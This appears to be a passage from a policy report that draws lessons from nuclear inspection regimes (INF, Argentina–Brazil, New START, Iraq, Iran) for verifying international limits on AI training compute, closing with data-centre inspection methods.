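*Making Life Harder for Iran's Bomb Advocates* (Bunn, 2015) argued in August that the deal had reduced Iran's risk of a major foreign attack to "almost nothing". Bunn thought Israel could not realistically strike if all the major powers opposed it. This is compatible with Long's prediction, which was about how well an attack would work rather than how likely it was. No state bombed Iran's nuclear plants while the United States was in the deal. The danger for Iran was that this political protection could end in a day, while outsiders would keep what they had learned.

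Some later events fit Long's prediction. On 18 June 2025 the IAEA said that Israel had hit centrifuge production sites at Karaj and in Tehran, both of which the agency had monitored under the 2015 deal. These were the kind of targets Long had in mind. The agency's reports had also described activity at Natanz and Fordow in detail for years, and it publishes many of them, so military planners could read them without having a spy in the inspection team.

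But this does not establish that inspection data guided the bombs. An Iranian opposition group had exposed Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed Fordow in 2009 before inspectors had visited it. Karaj had already been attacked in June 2021. Iranian officials then said they were investigating whether saboteurs had used the IAEA's cameras there, an idea that Grossi called absurd. Israel had good sources of its own, as it showed in 2018 when its agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran.

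The reported strike on the Isfahan enrichment plant is a small piece of evidence against Iran's theory. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that attackers had struck the plant, which inspectors had never entered and could not locate precisely. If the report is true, the attackers may have relied on their own intelligence or simply hit the plant while bombing the larger nuclear complex at Isfahan.

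Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. This allegation comes from a party to the war and is much more serious than the claim that planners read the agency's reports. In Iraq, by contrast, the United States reportedly acknowledged using inspections to collect intelligence. Confirming Iran's accusation would require targeting files or testimony from people who saw the data being passed on.

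Inspection findings can also help an attacker justify a war. *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, published by Al-Manar, a broadcaster run by the Iranian-backed group Hezbollah, points out that IAEA warnings preceded both rounds of attacks. The Board's finding came one day before the 2025 strikes, and the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) came one day before the 2026 war. This timing doesn't show that the agency caused either attack, since campaigns on that scale take far longer than a day to prepare and the Board meets on a regular schedule. But a public finding of non-compliance is useful to a government that already intends to strike, even if the agency guards its confidential data perfectly.

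A rival can find the largest AI data centres without inspectors, but inspectors could reveal which building held the newest chips, how the cooling and backup power worked, and, after an attack, how much had survived. Enforcing a cap on training computation does not require sharing all of this, so negotiators could have inspectors report each site's chip count and total computation but withhold floor plans and equipment layouts from the rival. This would work less well for secret sites, because naming one in a report would reveal its location to the rival.

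## Inspections that rivals accepted

For most of the Cold War the Soviet Union made much the same complaint as Iran, that inspectors would be spies. Then in 1987 it agreed to let American officers live beside one of its missile factories. Argentina and Brazil, which had each built a uranium enrichment plant in secret, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other. American and Russian officers were still counting warheads at each other's bases in early 2020. All these governments had secrets to keep, so their negotiators had to find measurements that would show whether each side was complying and reveal little else.

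### Why Washington dropped its own proposal

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The missile that most worried the United States, the Soviet SS-20, had a mobile launcher. Satellites could count fixed launchers for SALT I, but mobile launchers could move at night. Coe and Vaynman explain that the United States therefore needed inspectors to confirm that the Soviet Union had destroyed its missiles and was not building more. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", with almost unlimited access to missile-related sites.

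Some American officials supported this demand because they expected Moscow to refuse. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2012), parts of the Reagan administration wanted no agreement and argued for inspections they knew were unrealistic. Time reported in 1987 that some hard-liners saw strict inspection as a way to make the Soviet Union reject a treaty.

The tactic failed when the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted intrusive inspections in principle in October 1986. In April 1987 he offered the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, a system that went further than the American one, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). American officials now faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the American proposal because they feared that Moscow might agree to it. A Pentagon official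 told Time that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin-Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall".

Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, recalls in an oral history, ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), that whenever his team closed one loophole, it thought of another and asked for more access. Eventually the draft would have let Soviet inspectors demand entry to a Kellogg's cereal factory to check whether missiles were being built there.

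In August 1987 the United States scaled back its plan for verifying the missile treaty. Officials said this was because Gorbachev had just accepted a complete ban, whereas the earlier plan would have left each side 100 warheads. The argument was sound, because a single missile proves a violation of a complete ban, while inspectors enforcing a limit have to count every missile. Fear of spying also played a part. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*) that the revision removed provisions Moscow could have used to spy on unrelated Western sites.

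The final treaty, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, allows inspections only at places that the two sides had listed or agreed on. This fits Coe and Vaynman's account better than the National Security Archive's description of the treaty as based on the "any time and place" proposal. In the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the CIA's deputy director acknowledged the gap these limits left, saying the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviet Union had no missile hidden somewhere on its territory.

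### One factory gate on each side

The August plan put no inspectors at missile factories because the factories were supposed to close. But Soviet negotiators said their country would keep making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile, at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. Workers there had also assembled the SS-20. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railway cars, so the plant could have shipped one disguised as the other.

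The solution was to have up to 30 American inspectors live at Votkinsk from July 1988. They could patrol the plant's perimeter and check what came out at any hour, but they could not go inside. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history, they looked for differences between the stages of the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25 had three, the second 3.07 metres long. Inspectors measured and weighed vehicles to see which could hold a banned missile. An X-ray machine called CargoScan imaged the larger railway cars, so that inspectors could tell the two missiles apart without learning the technical details of the permitted one. Glitman recalls that no such machine existed when negotiators wrote it into the treaty.

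Eight times a year, inspectors could also choose a canister at random and look inside. If one canister in ten had held an SS-20, and each choice were independent, the chance of finding at least one would have been:

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

If one in four containers had held an SS-20, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 90 percent. So opening containers was a useful check against large-scale cheating even if the X-ray machine failed, but it could easily have missed a single missile.

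The United States made no comparable missile, so the two sides agreed that Soviet inspectors would watch a plant at Magna, Utah, that had produced rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Both sides had equal inspection rights but used them differently. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported 28 television cameras at Votkinsk and four at Magna. American inspectors measured vehicles with an infrared scanner, while Soviet inspectors used a long striped pole.

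Away from the factories, inspectors first checked the numbers each side had declared, then watched the destruction of the missiles. Each side could also make 185 short-notice visits to listed bases and former bases: 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. For up to three years, either side could ask the other to open the garage roofs at a base for long-range mobile missiles, which the treaty did not ban, and display the missiles to satellites. The host had six hours to comply, and no inspector had to visit.

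By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 declared missiles. This is good evidence that the system worked for declared weapons, but the incentive to cheat was weak. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the Soviet Union could simply build more long-range missiles, since the United States had stopped observing the SALT II limits on them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this weak incentive meant the treaty could work with a lower chance of detecting violations. A developer that could gain a decisive lead from one forbidden training run would have a much stronger reason to cheat.

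Russia later deployed a missile that the treaty prohibited, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The right to inspect had expired in 2001, after only 13 years, although the ban had no end date. The violation therefore shows the danger of letting inspections end before the limit they are meant to check, but little about how well the inspectors did their work.

### Argentina and Brazil

In the late 1970s Argentina and Brazil were under military rule and competing for influence in South America. Neither had joined the NPT, which both considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. Argentina announced in 1983 that it had built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and Brazil announced in 1987 that it could also enrich uranium. Neither country had a bomb, but at a base in the Amazon region Brazil's armed forces had dug a deep shaft that looked suitable for testing one.

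Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved long before inspections began. In 1979 the two countries and Paraguay settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River, and in 1980 Argentina and Brazil, both under military rule, signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. An elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office in Argentina in December 1983, and a civilian, José Sarney, became president of Brazil in March 1985. That November they issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy. Alfonsín showed Sarney the plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Sarney showed Alfonsín a Brazilian enrichment plant in 1988. These tours made technical visits much less of a novelty for both armed forces, although they involved no measurements.

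Two new presidents, Fernando Collor of Brazil and Carlos Menem of Argentina, introduced the formal system. Collor publicly closed the test shaft in September 1990, and in November he and Menem announced a common system for tracking nuclear material. A treaty in July 1991 set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run it. In December the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that gave the IAEA the right to inspect too.

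Argentina and Brazil declare their nuclear material to a joint agency, ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. Most of the inspectors have regular jobs in their own country's nuclear sector and work for ABACC when it needs them. Each country therefore learns directly what the other is doing, instead of getting a summary from an international body. Each government also appoints two of the four members of the commission that oversees the agency.

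It could also make collusion easier, since two governments that both wanted to hide something could agree to overlook it. The IAEA reduces that risk because it inspects separately and has to reach its own conclusions.

Brazil wanted to keep the design of its centrifuges secret, so it put panels around the machines at its Resende plant. In 2004 it had a public dispute with the IAEA about how much inspectors could see. They agreed that inspectors could examine the pipes and valves while the centrifuges stayed hidden. Inspectors can find out whether anyone is diverting uranium without learning how the centrifuge works, because they need to know how much uranium goes in, how much comes out, and whether there is another way out.

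Argentina and Brazil had more reason to accept inspectors than the superpowers did. Neither had nuclear weapons whose location or condition an inspector could reveal, and both wanted foreign nuclear technology, which suppliers were reluctant to sell to countries without full inspections. A joint agency also let them offer those inspections without first joining the NPT, which Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

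### New START

The New START treaty, which came into force in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, such as storage depots.

At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and the host removed its nose cone so they could count the warheads. The host could put covers over the warheads to hide their appearance, as long as inspectors could still count them. If the host said that an object was not a warhead, inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm that it was not nuclear. Inspectors could learn little about a whole arsenal from one missile, but the host had declared how many warheads that missile carried before knowing which one they would choose.

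The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START. Each side was allowed 18 a year, or 324 between them over nine years, so both used almost their full quotas. The inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when relations were worse than at any time since the Cold War.

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred inspectors from its sites, complaining that sanctions and flight restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases, and Putin said that the West had helped. He called it absurd for Western governments to ask to inspect such bases. Iran has made a very similar argument since 2025. The argument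 is more plausible for bombers than for missile silos, which do not move and whose locations the Americans already knew.

The United States responded by withholding data and, in June 2023, by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to readmit inspectors. President Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension. Without inspections, the two countries can still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on a missile.

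### How the rules protected secrets

Reciprocity made governments moderate their demands. An American negotiator who asked to see inside a Soviet factory had to consider which American factory he would open in return. Reciprocity could also keep inspectors in place, since both countries would have lost the right to monitor a factory gate in the other if the Soviet Union had stopped making SS-25s and similar missiles for a year. But it can also make an inspection regime collapse quickly, as it did under New START, when each side answered the other's refusals with its own.

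Negotiators could keep measurements narrow because they chose limits that were easy to check. The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched cruise missiles in its range, including those with conventional warheads. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Perle Backs Non-Nuclear Cruise Missiles* said permitting conventional ones would have been a "verification nightmare", since inspectors would have had to examine the warheads and might have seen how the missiles were wired. The broader ban was easier to check, but the United States gave up weapons it might have wanted. Similarly, a ban on all large AI training runs would need less intrusive inspection than a ban on only the dangerous ones, but would rule out a larger number of useful models.

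Quotas limited how often a rival could inspect, but they also made short-notice visits routine. An American team using one of its 18 annual visits did not have to produce evidence first. Its visit also carried no accusation, whereas North Korea had taken the IAEA's request for a special inspection as one.

Each agreement also gave the parties somewhere to settle technical arguments. The INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission, which either side could convene. Its most serious test came in March 1990, when a missile left Votkinsk during a dispute over whether CargoScan was ready for use. The US Secretary of State intervened, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) called the American protest probably the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. By the end of the month CargoScan was working under new procedures, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The commission had settled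 many of the rules for the equipment the previous December, so the argument was over how to apply them. It also helped that both governments wanted to sign further treaties that year.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, and that the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could later expand. This is sensible if there is time, but the first INF inspections came more than six years after formal talks began, and frontier AI models would change far more over that period than missiles did.

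### Whether trust came first

Critics of arms control used to say that it was possible only when relations were good enough to make it unnecessary. If so, the three agreements are poor precedents for rivals who distrust each other, because better relations would explain both the inspections and the compliance. Perkovich replies in *No Losers* that restraint can also help create better relations.

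The dates partly support the critics. Argentina and Brazil had been on better terms for more than a decade when they created ABACC. New START followed an American effort to "reset" relations with Russia in 2009, less than a year after Russia's war with Georgia. Much of the treaty's inspection system also came from an earlier treaty.

*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) cites the INF Treaty as an example of agreement during tense relations. It argues that a state need not trust its rival to comply, only believe that the rival sees some benefit in a deal. The treaty is an imperfect example. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks in November 1983 and returned in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power. Relations then improved, but in April 1987 the US Senate urged Secretary of State Shultz not to go to Moscow because of a spy scandal at the American embassy.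 That August, President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of massacring civilians in Afghanistan, where its troops were still fighting.

Before 1987, Soviet leaders had also come to see inspection as less dangerous. Memoirs and Politburo records cited by Coe and Vaynman suggest that the leaders came to believe the military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. In this view, which did not require Gorbachev to trust Reagan, inspectors might embarrass the generals but would not help the United States win a war.

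In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman offers an explanation for when such openings occur. A state sure that its rival will cheat sees no point in a deal, and a state sure that its rival will comply has little need for a formal one. New leaders, a scandal or public unrest in the rival country can make a state less certain of what its rival will do. A previously hostile state may then think cooperation is worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring. A previously friendly state may want a formal agreement as a hedge, with light monitoring such as an exchange of data.

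Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gains 10 from a deal if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 without inspectors but only 5 with them, because it finds out sooner. Inspections expose secrets, a loss of 2 to the state. Having no deal is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Value of a deal without inspectors | Value of a deal with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
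| 90 percent | −17 | −5.5 |
| 50 percent | −5 | 0.5 |
| 10 percent | 7 | 6.5 |

The state prefers no deal if it sees a 90 percent chance that its rival will cheat, a deal with inspectors if it sees a 50 percent chance, and a deal without inspectors if it sees a 10 percent chance.

The INF Treaty is Vaynman's leading example, and it fits the theory well. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were trying to work out how the Iran-Contra scandal had affected Reagan, and in September 1987 American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Argentina and Brazil fit only partly. Both had new governments, as the theory predicts, but by 1991 they were friendly enough that the theory would predict light monitoring, and they chose full inspections. Pressure from nuclear suppliers probably explains the difference. The theory is also hard to test on individual cases,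 because most countries have some political upheaval every few years, so one will usually precede any agreement. Vaynman claims only that volatility makes agreements more likely on average.

The evidence that inspections created trust once they began is weaker. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow at the time, thought that the Soviet offer on verification became a symbol of growing trust and made further agreements possible, but this happened before any inspector had arrived. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency later credited "growing trust" from years of inspections with helping the two countries secure and dismantle other weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. The agency is not a neutral judge, since inspecting is part of its job, and the end of the Cold War would have made that cooperation easier even without inspections.

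New START inspections continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea, so they did not depend on good relations. But relations kept getting worse throughout those years, even though each side had visited the other's nuclear bases more than 150 times.

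## When inspection raises tension and when it lowers it

New START inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea, while in Iraq and North Korea the inspections themselves became a point of conflict. Inspectors mainly change what each government believes about the other, and tension rises or falls depending on what the governments then do.

Inspection can make a rivalry worse even when nobody is cheating, because much of what inspectors report is ambiguous. A state that complies may refuse a visit or produce an odd measurement, just as a cheat may. A government that already distrusts its rival tends to read such evidence as a sign of guilt. The inspected state can anticipate this, so before it grants access it considers how its rival will interpret the findings and respond. If it expects to suffer whether or not it complies, it has little reason to cooperate, and its obstruction then seems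 to confirm the suspicion.

### Reading a refusal as guilt

Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be cheating or complying. It believes that cheats obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time and innocent states 10 percent of the time. If the rival now refuses a visit, the chance that it is cheating is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 percent

If innocent states in fact obstruct 80 percent of the time, the same refusal means much less:

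0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 percent

The government started at 50 percent, so it has learned almost nothing from the refusal. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent states refuse, which depends on what else the inspectors would see. American officials got this wrong in Iraq because, according to Coe and Vaynman, they were largely unaware of how much inspections threatened Saddam Hussein. Repeated refusals add little evidence if they all come from the same fear.

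An inspection that finds nothing may not reassure anyone. If a government thinks inspectors would catch a cheat only 20 percent of the time, a clean inspection lowers its estimate of the chance that its rival is cheating from 50 percent to only 44 percent. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, and Coe and Vaynman describe these judgments as almost entirely presumption. Iraq had hidden things so well in the past that analysts did not expect to see direct evidence.

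Companies have the same problem with trade secrets. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, describes a dispute in which the European Union accused South Korea of unfair shipbuilding practices. South Korea refused to hand over its shipbuilders' input costs, saying competitors could use them. The case could not be settled without those figures. The Europeans could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding a violation. An AI company that refused to show its training code would leave a rival equally unsure.

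A government can make refusals more informative by asking for less. If inspectors ask only for a chip count and a power reading, few innocent companies will object, so an objection is a good reason for suspicion.

### A finding without an agreed remedy

An inspection system that covers many sites will produce false alarms, and they may easily outnumber the true ones. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centres, one of which is cheating. Their test detects a cheating site 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags an innocent site 1 percent of the time.

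True alarms: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

False alarms: 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10

Share of alarms that are true: 0.9 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 8 percent

About eleven in twelve alarms would be false, even though the test sounds accurate. A government that treated every alarm as a violation would usually be wrong, and the accused side would know that the accusation was false.

A second test of the same quality on the flagged sites would raise the share of true alarms to about 89 percent if its errors were independent of the first test's. That condition is hard to meet, because a large but permitted inference job that looks like training on one instrument may well look like training on another. The second test would also clear some cheats that the first had caught, so the two together would catch 81 percent of cheats instead of 90.

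Even a correct finding can cause a crisis, as it did in North Korea, if the sides have not agreed how to correct a violation. Egel and Vaynman point out that the usual punishment for breaking an arms agreement is to break it in return or withdraw, which destroys the agreement, and that few early treaties provided anything milder. The 2015 deal with Iran did, by letting the other parties restore sanctions without leaving and letting Iran win relief by returning to the limits. But this was a remedy for Iranian cheating, and it could not preserve the deal once the United States had left.

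Rivals have sometimes lived with a known violation for years. Egel and Vaynman cite a radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States stayed in that treaty and signed the INF Treaty in 1987, two years before Moscow dealt with the violation. They also cite Soviet breaches of SALT II, a weaker example because the United States stopped observing that agreement's limits. A large radar takes years to build, so there was time to argue about it. Governments would have far less time to argue about a forbidden training run that could finish in two weeks.

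### Findings that help an attacker or competitor

The CIA had already recognised the transparency–security trade-off in a 1951 report that Coe and Vaynman quote. Inspectors can reduce a rival's motive for attacking by showing that there is no forbidden programme, but they can also make the rival better able to attack. Which effect is larger depends on how clear the findings are.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government gains 100 from destroying a secret programme and loses 30 by attacking, whether or not the attack succeeds. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the programme exists, multiplied by the chance of destroying it, is more than 30 percent.

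| | Chance that a programme exists | Chance of destroying it | Value of an attack, before its cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No inspectors** | 50 percent | 50 percent | 25 |
| **Inspectors, clear result of innocence** | 10 percent | 90 percent | 9 |
| **Inspectors, ambiguous result** | 50 percent | 90 percent | 45 |

In this example, the government doesn't attack if there are no inspectors, and it has even less reason to attack if inspectors convincingly show that the sites are clean. But if inspectors learn the layout of the sites without establishing what happens there, an attack becomes worthwhile even though nobody's suspicions have changed.

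Fear of attack alone can raise tension, even if no one has ever used an inspector's notes to choose a target. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can expel inspectors before it starts to arm, but this brings immediate punishment, so it is worth doing only if the state would otherwise be dangerously exposed. A state that expects an attack also has reason to expel them. Its rival cannot tell the two cases apart from the expulsion itself, and may conclude that it has little time left to strike. Inspectors are therefore most likely to lose access in a crisis, when both governments most need reliable information.

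Inspectors can also help a competitor even in peacetime. A company whose methods leak through inspection loses its lead, and if the leak lets the rival catch up, the agreement will have sped up the race it was supposed to slow.

### Compliance that earns nothing

Suppose sanctions do a state 10 units of harm, and admitting inspectors does it 2 units of harm by exposing secrets. The state gains by admitting them only if this raises the chance of ending the sanctions by more than 20 percentage points. Doubling the harm from sanctions lowers that threshold to 10 points. But if the state thinks the sanctions will continue whether or not it admits inspectors, making them harsher gives it no reason to comply.

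*Sanctions with Inspectors* calls this the assurance dilemma and checks it against eight episodes in Iraq between 1981 and 2003. Threats against Iraq were highly credible in all eight. Iraq made concessions in three episodes when the promise of relief was at least moderately credible, and refused in four when it was not. The exception is Iraq's readmission of inspectors in 2002. This pattern fits the argument well, but it is closer to an illustration than a test, because the same author rated both the promises and the concessions for a single country whose history he already knew.

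A powerful state's promise may not be believable even if the officials who make it are sincere. Rolf Ekéus later said that his strategy as UNSCOM's chairman depended on a credible prospect that sanctions would end, and that American leaders were politically unable to end them. France and Russia wanted to reward partial compliance, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Military threats can also shorten the time available for inspection. American forces near Iraq had helped get inspectors into the country, but in early 2003 the Pentagon told the White House that those forces could not stay ready for war through the summer, which limited how long the inspectors had to finish.

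A training limit that bound both sides would partly avoid this problem. Each side would get the other's restraint in return, which inspectors could check, rather than a promise of later relief. The problem would return if one government also expected something outside the limit, such as an end to chip export controls.

### The disclosure dilemma

Governments often learn about cheating from spies or intercepted messages before any inspector does. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that governments often want to reveal such evidence but hold back because doing so would show how they got it. The rival could then change its codes, move its equipment or arrest the informant.

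The United States accepted this drawback during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when it published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The pictures won support for President Kennedy and put pressure on Moscow, but the director of the CIA later reported that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection. In 1978, however, the United States withheld clear signs that Pakistan had lied about a secret nuclear weapons programme, although publishing them would have made it easier to organise international pressure.

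Removing the sensitive details does little to solve the problem, because an accusation without its evidence is hard to check and comes from a government with an obvious interest in the answer. Showing the evidence only to close allies is not enough either. Carnegie and Carson give the example of an American government that would trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but needs the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

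Exposing a violation can also encourage other states to cheat. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that a state may feel directly threatened by the violation and arm in self-defence, or may learn that cheating is more common than it thought, and so less shameful. They expect a government that supports the rules to conceal a violation when exposing it would not stop the cheat but would probably provoke others.

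They tested this on 13 cases of secret nuclear programmes, counting Iraq before and after 1990 separately, and used declassified documents to establish what American officials believed. In five cases (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990), officials thought that the state would not give in and that others might well follow it. The United States concealed what it knew in all five and disclosed it in the other eight. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of Israel's programme in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself."

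The documents are good evidence of what officials feared, but they cannot show that exposure would have led other states to arm. Egel and Vaynman observe that North Korea's exit from the NPT did not start a rush for nuclear weapons, and that few states copied Syria's use of chemical weapons. Publicity can even bring rivals together. Brazil did not give in to American pressure over its nuclear programme. According to Carnegie and Carson, the pressure angered Brazil and Argentina enough that they started cooperating with each other.

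Concealing violations has a drawback, because once states know that violations may go unannounced, silence no longer reassures them. This would matter a great deal between two AI rivals. If Washington might hide a Chinese violation to protect a source, American companies could not take its silence as proof that China was complying.

One solution is for an international body to receive the evidence in confidence, check it, and publish only its conclusions. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers sharing intelligence with inspectors risky for both the spies and the inspectors but critical to effective verification. In Iraq, inspectors' links with intelligence services made them look like agents of a hostile power. Leaks are another risk. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few countries to break into his organisation's computers,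 but still found the system useful because it kept everyone else out. This is less reassuring for AI, because the country most likely to break in would be the rival itself.

Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, link better protection of intelligence at the IAEA to governments sharing more of it and to fewer suspected nuclear facilities. But the agency also gained wider powers after 1991, and the end of the Cold War made it easier to unite governments against a violator. Either change could explain some of the fall in suspected facilities.

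### When inspection calms a rivalry

Inspection can lower tension only if both governments prefer the limit to an open race. A government that wants to leave the agreement will use any finding as an excuse, however good the inspectors are.

For inspection to lower tension, a complying state must be able to pass it without serious harm, and its rival must agree in advance what counts as passing. Otherwise the rival can answer each clean result by demanding another visit. The two sides can work some of this out before anything is at stake. American and Soviet scientists jointly tried out instruments for monitoring nuclear tests, and both governments changed their minds about what the instruments could measure. Joint trials at a few data centres would show how often ordinary work sets off an alarm, making the first real alarm less of a shock.

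Governments also need time to investigate an alarm before they must act. Whether they have it depends on how soon cheating would give a rival an advantage, as well as on how fast the inspectors work. A government that needs three weeks to check an alarm about a two-week run will feel pressure to respond before it knows whether the rival cheated.

Rewards work best in instalments, because each side can see the other keep a small promise before it takes a larger risk. If all the rewards come at the end, the inspected state must give up its secrets long before it learns whether it will receive them. But with instalments, a state can take the early rewards and then stop cooperating.

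Inspectors can lower tension between rivals by producing evidence that governments are free to share. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over one another's territory, the United States collected information that helped it respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. Egel and Vaynman explain that a government can share such information without revealing its own sources. Rivals may still disagree about what the shared evidence means, but they no longer have to rely on each other's intelligence claims.

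### Whether inspection causes the tension

Inspectors tend to go where hostility is already high, as doctors go where people are ill. If so, the crises around them may be a result of the hostility that brought them there, and the mechanisms above may explain very little. Inspection could even be calming rivalries while appearing to inflame them, as these invented figures show:

| | Crises with inspectors | Crises without inspectors |
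|---|---|---|
| **Hostile rivalries** | 32 of 80 (40 percent) | 12 of 20 (60 percent) |
| **Milder rivalries** | 1 of 20 (5 percent) | 8 of 80 (10 percent) |
| **All rivalries** | 33 of 100 (33 percent) | 20 of 100 (20 percent) |

Inspectors reduce the risk of a crisis in both kinds of rivalry considered here. Crises are still more common where there are inspectors, but only because most inspectors are in hostile places.

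The bias can also go in the opposite direction. The Security Council imposed inspectors on Iraq after a war, but Argentina and Brazil invited each other's inspectors because their relations had already improved. Comparing the two cases would make imposed inspections look more harmful, and voluntary ones more helpful, than they are.

Hostility clearly came first in Iraq, and it explains why the United States was inclined to believe the worst, but it doesn't explain the timing of every change. Analysts trusted Iraq less after its disclosures of 1995, and North Korea became less cooperative after the laboratory results. In both cases, relations got worse shortly after the inspections produced new information, and records or participants' accounts connect the two. This is reasonable evidence that inspection can add to tension, but it doesn't show how much or how often.

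The comparative studies don't directly test whether inspection raises or lowers tension. Coe and Vaynman's cases cover arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they chose the cases for variety and examined whether rivals reached a deal. The statistical work on the IAEA measures shared intelligence and suspected facilities. A direct test would have to compare rivalries that were equally hostile before inspections began, or find inspections that started or stopped for reasons unrelated to the rivalry.

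Inspections have twice stopped for reasons other than hostility, so these cases avoid the selection problem. The pandemic halted New START inspections, but the two governments still extended the treaty in early 2021, which suggests that rivals can do without inspectors for a while. The INF inspections expired on schedule, and Russia's later violation of the treaty suggests that a long absence is riskier. Both cases are weak evidence, because there are only two and so much else was happening at the time.

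## Checking what a declared data centre did without exposing its secrets

An AI developer facing an inspection would worry most about what inspectors might take away. A copy of the model weights would be the worst loss, and the training code and data would show a competitor how to build the next model. Customers' requests may contain medical details, business plans or the work of an intelligence agency. Inspectors walking through the building would also see how its locks, guards and networks are arranged, which would help a thief or a saboteur.

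Inspectors have several ways to check a declared data centre, meaning one that its owner has reported under the agreement. Counting the chips exposes few secrets, but it proves little about what they were used for. Rerunning the owner's calculations proves far more, but it requires a computer that can read the code and the model weights. Much of the recent research is about how to build one that won't leak them.

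### Counting and sealing the chips

Scher and Thiergart describe the simplest method. Inspectors visit the site, compare the chips with the owner's declaration, and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. The method needs no new technology, so inspectors could start as soon as the owner let them in.

Inspectors can use a count of the chips to work out the most a site could have computed. At the speeds calculated earlier, 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a cap that high, inspectors could largely ignore a site of this size unless it was working with others. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chips would reach the limit in 29 days, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were being used for.

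If an agreement requires some chips to stay off, inspectors can seal the racks and check that they draw no power. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how rival states could check each other's AI chips, describes seals as useful but unlikely to stop a highly capable state on their own. It proposes adding cameras, guards and random equipment checks.

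### Telling training from inference by power use

The X-ray machine at Votkinsk could distinguish two missiles without revealing the permitted one's design. A power meter might similarly distinguish training from inference on AI chips without exposing the developer's secrets. In a large training run, the chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

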